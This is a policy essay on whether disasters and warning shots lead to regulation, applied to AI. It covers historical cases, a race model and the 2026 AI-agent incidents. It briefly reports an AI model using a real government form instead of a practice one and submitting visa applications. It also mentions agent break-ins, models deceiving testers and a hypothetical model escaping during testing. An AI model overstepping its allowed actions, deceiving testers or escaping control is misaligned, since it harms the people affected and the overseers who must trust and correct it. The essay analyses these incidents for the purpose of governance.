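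Avian flu drew attention in Congress even though there were very few cases. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of new cases of several diseases with mentions of those diseases in the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor. They estimate that a typical rise in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million in a quarter, went with an increase of almost 70% in mentions. For avian flu, a typical rise of about eight cases went with an increase of 32%. Congress was responding to what avian flu might become. Because the outbreak spread slowly, officials had time to reconsider how to manage an epidemic and which liability rules should apply to vaccines.

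### Conditions that helped

Five conditions recur in the successful cases, though not all of them were present each time:

- an institution that could organise a response;
- clear evidence of what had caused the harm;
- for treaties, harm that crossed borders;
- powerful parties whose interests favoured action;
- a solution that somebody had already worked out.

Of the factors that help a disaster bring regulation, having a solution ready has the most consistent record. Norway's system, the IAEA's guidelines and the framework convention on ozone all existed before the events that led governments to use them. Having a draft also saves time, which matters if Kingdon is right that opportunities for policy change pass quickly.

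An existing institution helps countries cooperate after a disaster, but it isn't enough. The World Health Organization had decades of experience when COVID-19 began, and the pandemic harmed people in almost every country, yet cooperation was still difficult. America and China were soon disputing the origin of the virus, whereas investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor. National interests also diverged, because rich countries bought vaccines for their own people first.

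These conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than beforehand. Almost every serious problem has attracted some proposals, and a historian who knows which one became law can call it the ready solution. The conditions also overlap, as when DuPont's substitutes were both part of the solution and the reason its interests changed. Seven cases can't show which of the five conditions are necessary for regulation.

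### The disasters that nobody remembers

These seven disasters, like the AI failures described earlier, are well known partly because of the response to them, so judging by them alone probably overstates the effect of severity. A better test starts with all the disasters in a large group of countries.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries that had promised to follow an international plan for reducing the damage from floods, storms and other natural hazards. Each government had graded its own progress on 22 activities on a scale of 1 to 5. The study compared grades from 2007 to 2011 with those from 2011 to 2015 to see whether countries improved more if they had suffered unusually severe disasters in the earlier period. It measured severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses, relative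 to each country's own history.

About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with worse disasters didn't report more of it and, if anything, reported slightly less. Australia's death toll was nearly three times its long-term average and Canada's was less than half, yet both reported almost no change in policy. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths than usual, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study and Japan almost none.

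One possible explanation is that a severe disaster uses up the money and staff that prevention would need. Another is that politicians argue over blame for months afterward or rush to restore normal life.

The study relies on governments' grades of their own work, which may be too generous, and an average of 22 activities could hide one important new law. Countries that were already well prepared had less room to improve, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for starting grades. Disasters caused by companies might have a stronger effect than floods, which have no manufacturer to regulate. Even so, the study is better evidence about the usual effect of severity than a list of famous accidents.

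Severity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. Three Mile Island and the ozone hole brought strong rules without a death toll, while COVID-19 and the countries where bad disasters changed nothing show that severity isn't enough. It can still help when other conditions are in place, as it probably did after Piper Alpha. Feared harm can matter as much as actual harm, which fits Congress's reaction to the agent break-ins of 2026.

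### AI incidents as a route to regulation

Lupo expects AI regulation to develop as it did for cars, aircraft and oil platforms, largely in response to accidents. Complex technologies have weaknesses that nobody finds until something fails, and companies may keep their designs secret. An investigation can reveal both.

Many of the accidents in this history were too small to change the law alone. In 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, mostly in crashes that few people heard about. Safety policy had concentrated on improving roads and drivers, but the mounting deaths helped to make carmakers responsible for limiting injuries in crashes, for example with seat belts. International language tests for pilots and air traffic controllers came from an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001, which together killed 1,460 people. Countries had until March 2011 to comply,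 almost ten years after the last of those accidents.

To see whether AI law was developing in this way, Lupo compared three public archives of AI incidents with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and found a partial match. In one archive, more than a fifth of incidents involved governments, and about 40% of those involved the police, whose AI tools the proposal regulated strictly. But the proposal was also strict about AI in the courts, which accounted for only 11 incidents in that archive. Self-driving vehicles accounted for almost 9% of incidents in another archive, yet they weren't on the proposal's list of high-risk systems.

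Lupo acknowledges that this comparison can't establish how far incidents influenced the Commission. The publicity incidents received may have mattered more than their number. In one well-known case, critics accused COMPAS, an American program for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, of racial bias. The Commission also made its proposal when evidence from incidents was still scarce, and Lupo attributes much of the rush to regulate AI to fear and uncertainty. Europe's main AI law is therefore another example of regulators acting without waiting for a disaster.

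Most AI incidents get little response of any kind. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Only 48 had a recorded response, usually a public acknowledgement by the organisation involved. That figure is probably too low, because the database's editors began recording responses only in 2023. But the database relies on media reports, so the incidents that attracted the least attention aren't in it.

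Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible didn't reliably lead to more accountability. Many incidents involving large technology companies led to few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for new laws came after incidents in which the maker was unknown. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two. It contrasts self-driving cars, where companies quickly paused operations after fatal crashes, with deepfakes, where the release of new image generators led to no comparable restraint. A known company has a reputation to protect and a regulator to satisfy, so it may change its behaviour without a new law. When the people doing the harm are anonymous, victims have nobody to sue and may turn to legislators. Whether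 those responsible can be identified would then affect who responds, as well as how strongly. But the evidence for this is thin. The six months after a crash include both the alarm and the company's response, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

Regulation can grow out of many small incidents only if someone records them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. A law that requires reports of only the most serious failures will leave officials with few of the kind of smaller cases that revealed a pattern in aviation.

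## The argument against waiting for a catastrophe

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to regulate advanced AI seriously only after a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger to the public or to governments. Some of them even hope for one. The argument against waiting has four premises:

1. The first severe AI failure may be irreversible.
2. Milder failures may not come first, or people may misread them.
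3. Legislatures work more slowly than AI developers.
4. Rules that governments write in a crisis may be the wrong ones.

If these are true, governments should act before a catastrophe.

### Whether the first severe failure could be the last

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system able to defeat humanity wouldn't make clumsy attempts that people could stop. Any failure that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system.

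They contrast AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, in which a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and NASA later landed people on the moon in six of seven attempts. NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood the spacecraft. When an AI system behaves strangely, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

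The argument about human extinction depends on whether developers can build a system powerful enough to cause it and whether that system would turn against people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. But some smaller disasters are irreversible too. Nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world, or be sure of deleting every copy of a stolen model.

Waiting can be a mistake even when people would recover from the catastrophe. In the worked example, the $1 billion precaution prevents about $5 billion of expected harm a year, so each year without it costs society about $4 billion on average. Waiting is worse when the harm is irreversible because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

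### What a useful warning would need

For a warning shot to lead to strict limits on AI development, several things would have to go right:

- It happens while there is still time to act.
- It is vivid and sudden enough to hold people's attention.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
- They want less AI development afterwards, and don't simply ask for more AI to defend them.
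- Somebody has a workable policy ready.

Three kinds of event that people often suggest as warning shots would each have trouble with some of these conditions.

| Condition | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Military use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid and sudden | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop | Doubtful, because it develops gradually and often in secret |
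| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful, because such attacks already happen | Doubtful |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Probably | Depends on the use |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely |

A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but its origin might be hard to establish, as scientists' continuing dispute over COVID-19 shows. Proving that an AI model had helped someone design the virus would be even harder, and the culprit might have spread the work over several models and accounts. Governments would also want AI's help in finding a vaccine, and a severe outbreak could keep them busy while AI development continued.

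Some attacks on infrastructure get much more public attention than others. In 2021, criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. A more technically sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 customers, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security community took notice. After an attack that used AI, companies might buy more AI to defend themselves. If a hostile country was responsible, the public would probably blame that country.

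Military AI is likely to make governments want more of it. A robot that takes a soldier's place in a dangerous attack may save that soldier's life, and a country that sees a rival's drones win a battle will want better drones.

People may also misread a disaster. Suppose an AI system caused deaths in intensive care units across a country. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and much of the public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the common cause. Even when people know the cause, they can draw different conclusions from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies responding that the danger was always bad users and that the companies must hurry to build better defences.

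These are good reasons to doubt that a disaster would halt AI development, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would lead to any useful rule. If a pandemic led governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, another attack would be less likely even if people wanted as much AI as before.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

Competitors might slow down by themselves once they saw how bad a disaster could be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. In his model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, each decide whether to be first to release an extremely powerful AI system. If the system is safe, the leader wins a prize. If it is unsafe, the disaster harms both sides equally. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected results are:

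- leader = (chance the system is safe × prize) − (chance it is unsafe × disaster) − investment
- follower = − (chance it is unsafe × disaster)

Each side compares leading with following by subtracting the second line from the first. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out:

advantage of leading = (chance the system is safe × prize) − investment

With invented figures, suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the prize is $1 trillion and the investment is $100 billion.

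| Cost of the disaster to each side | Expected result for the leader | Expected result for the follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | −$200 billion | −$1 trillion | $800 billion |
| $100 trillion | −$9.2 trillion | −$10 trillion | $800 billion |

Both sides expect to lose money, yet each still prefers to lead, even if the disaster would be ten times worse. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The damage from a nuclear war therefore still affects its decision and discourages an attack.

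The cancellation depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other will release its system anyway. If both waited, each would lose nothing instead of $200 billion. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study that found cooperation could be stable if the damage from a disaster exceeded the advantage of being first. He replies that, unlike the study's, the rivals in his model have already started racing. Whether the United States and China could still stop together is a political question that can't be settled with either model.

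A warning shot might also make people think a disaster is more likely, not just more costly. If their estimate of the chance that a system is safe fell from 90% to 50%, the advantage of leading would fall to $400 billion, and at 10% it would disappear. But a warning shot could speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose one side thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. With a $10 trillion disaster, letting the rival go first seems $1 trillion worse than before, and the difference grows with the size of the disaster.

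Tan proposes changing what each side stands to gain or lose. Governments could require developers to deposit money before releasing a system and to forfeit it if they release the system without a safety certificate. By his formula, the ideal deposit is twice the disaster's cost to each side, or $20 trillion here. He admits that nobody could pay that, though a smaller deposit would still help. Rivals could also agree to share the prize, and on these figures the follower would need about 48% of it.

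He concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race unless it leads to measures like these. But many people who count on a warning shot expect it to slow the race by prompting new laws. His model is a good reason not to rely on competitors' fear, though it doesn't show that legislators would fail to act.

### Slow laws and hasty ones

The EU AI Act shows how slowly legislation can move. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared during negotiations, and lawmakers added rules for such models before adopting the Act in 2024. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to start only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

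Writing rules early also carries a risk, since the Commission's first draft missed what soon became the most important kind of AI. A rule that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and report the results should stay useful longer than one that names a particular technology.

Legislatures can move quickly in an emergency, as Congress did when it passed a $2 trillion relief package within weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdowns. But they may not deal with the right problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists were openly debating whether a laboratory leak had caused it. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's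 government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

After an AI disaster, a government might ban the public from using new models but let companies keep training more powerful ones. That could be the right response to a harmful chatbot, but it would do little to stop a model from escaping during testing. The offshore safety rules Britain adopted after Piper Alpha show that a crisis can also produce sound law, especially when someone has already worked out a solution.

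### The White House's case for liability

Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks say existing liability law works better than new rules. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that holding developers responsible was the best safeguard. He also warned against "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two weeks later, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

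The threat of lawsuits is supposed to make companies careful before a disaster happens, so relying on liability doesn't mean waiting for one. Existing law already applies, and it doesn't require officials to guess what future systems will do. A developer with a licence might also excuse itself by saying that the government had approved its model. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent told CNBC that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to", and held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

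In the same interview, he imagined AI companies announcing a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and then asking the government to remove their liability. He is right that removing it would make them less careful. But liability can't deter extinction, or fully deter any other disaster whose damages the developer couldn't pay. A government can add direct rules for such risks without giving up liability.

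Bessent also overstated what at least one company wanted, which was far less than immunity for harm. According to FedScoop, Dario Amodei asked in an essay for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain conversations about safety.

The administration's position has also shifted. In March 2026 the White House advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive lawsuits, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bessent rejected exemptions in September, but in November the Super Intelligence Force recommended some relief. Reports differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes leniency from regulators towards companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by AI attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg,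 describes 12-month limits on liability that would encourage AI companies to report incidents.

If the relief covers only the victims of attacks, it is consistent with holding developers responsible. If it also covers developers, it weakens the threat that Bessent and Sacks rely on.

### Whether the risk is too uncertain to act on

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify burdensome policies. Tokson (2024) sets out their argument in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* to answer it. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that human extinction caused by AI is unlike any past event, so experts' probabilities are guesses, while the burden of a restriction is real. If guesses were enough, people could justify almost any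 restriction by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster.

Tokson replies that governments already act on risks they can't measure precisely, such as climate change and pandemics. He says most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. In the best-known such survey, conducted in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it that high, depending on how the question was worded.

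He also thinks experts have some basis for their estimates. They can separately estimate the chance that developers build an extremely capable system, the chance that its goals conflict with people's, and the chance that it then causes extinction, and multiply the three. They can draw on evidence that AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and sometimes pursue the wrong goal, and that humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

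The result can still be very uncertain. If the three estimates are 30%, 20% and 10%, their product is 0.6%. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 16%.

Some decisions require only confidence that the risk is above a certain level, such as 1 in 5,000 a year for the $1 billion precaution, rather than a precise figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows whether the risk is above that level either.

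Tokson also replies that governments facing this kind of uncertainty can use a "maximin" rule, choosing the policy with the best worst outcome. Strictly applied, the rule gives odd results. The precaution in the worked example only halves the chance of the catastrophe, so the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss with or without it, and a government following the rule would save the $1 billion. If a total ban made the catastrophe impossible, the government would choose the ban whatever it cost. Tokson's looser claim, that a meaningful reduction in catastrophic risk can justify regulation before anyone can measure the benefit, is more convincing.

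The disagreement matters most for expensive policies that would be hard to reverse, such as a long ban on building more powerful models. It matters much less for incident reporting, which costs little and would improve the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting.

### What the 2026 incidents taught

People who expect small failures to come first can cite the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. These injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, but led to lawsuits, investigations and bills in Congress. By contrast, in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs, such as models deceiving their testers, as a "collective shrug".

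Some responses were practical. In October the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report incidents to the government, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. The companies that had signed the White House's safety accord later agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

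Companies can learn only from failures they notice, and everyone else can learn only from failures that companies disclose. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice version of a government form but used the real form when the practice version wouldn't load. The model submitted 20 visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

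Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also found that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face attack. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, according to LawAI.

The incidents therefore count against the claim that nobody will respond until people die. But the response depended heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate, because neither liability bill had become law. Better barriers around AI agents may prevent further break-ins, but nobody yet knows whether they would stop a more capable system that was trying to escape.

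### Whether leaders need to see a disaster

Some people think governments could act decisively on AI without a smaller disaster to warn them first. An oil spill or a plane crash is unlikely to kill the politicians who failed to prevent it, so they can usually wait until one happens before acting. An AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. If they believed that, they might treat the risk like the threat of war.

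The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this idea. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed plans to rid the world of nuclear weapons, long before either could have destroyed the other. But they had already seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they couldn't agree on the details, so an arms race followed. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war.

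The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk backed him, although no catastrophe had occurred. But Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Bessent responded to talk of a 10% risk of extinction by discussing who should be liable. Trump and Bessent may not have believed the warnings. Leaders who believed them could still race if they expected a rival to go ahead anyway, as in Tan's model.

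### Laws written in advance

Governments could also prepare for a crisis without adopting every restriction now. A column in The Progressive proposes that legislators draft bills in advance, ready to pass when a disaster creates enough support. It also proposes passing a law now that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis began.

A draft bill saves time, but Congress still has to pass it. Suppose an agent is deleting a different hospital's records every hour, each deletion costs $50 million, and the agent's developer refuses to stop it. If Congress needed three weeks to pass a bill, 504 hospitals would lose their records, at a cost of about $25 billion. An official who already had the power to halt the agent might do so within three hours, after $150 million of damage.

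According to the column, no government body has the power to act on a reported AI catastrophe. The suspension of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 weakens that claim and shows why emergency powers need clear rules. Without such rules, officials could punish a company they disliked or suspend a model that hospitals depended on.

A good emergency law would specify what evidence officials need, who makes the decision and how long an order lasts. It would also include a plan for keeping essential services running. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before any suspension, which protects developers but delays the suspension. Legislators could instead allow a suspension of a few days and require a judge to approve anything longer. They could test the arrangements in exercises, as governments do for nuclear accidents, and update them as AI changes.

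Emergency powers would let officials act without waiting for legislation and reduce the danger of hasty rules. They would help much less if the first severe failure were irreversible or if nobody recognised the warning. Officials can't switch off a stolen model running on somebody else's computers, and they won't stop a system that everyone believes is safe. For those cases, governments would need rules that apply before a model is released or stolen, such as security requirements and independent testing.
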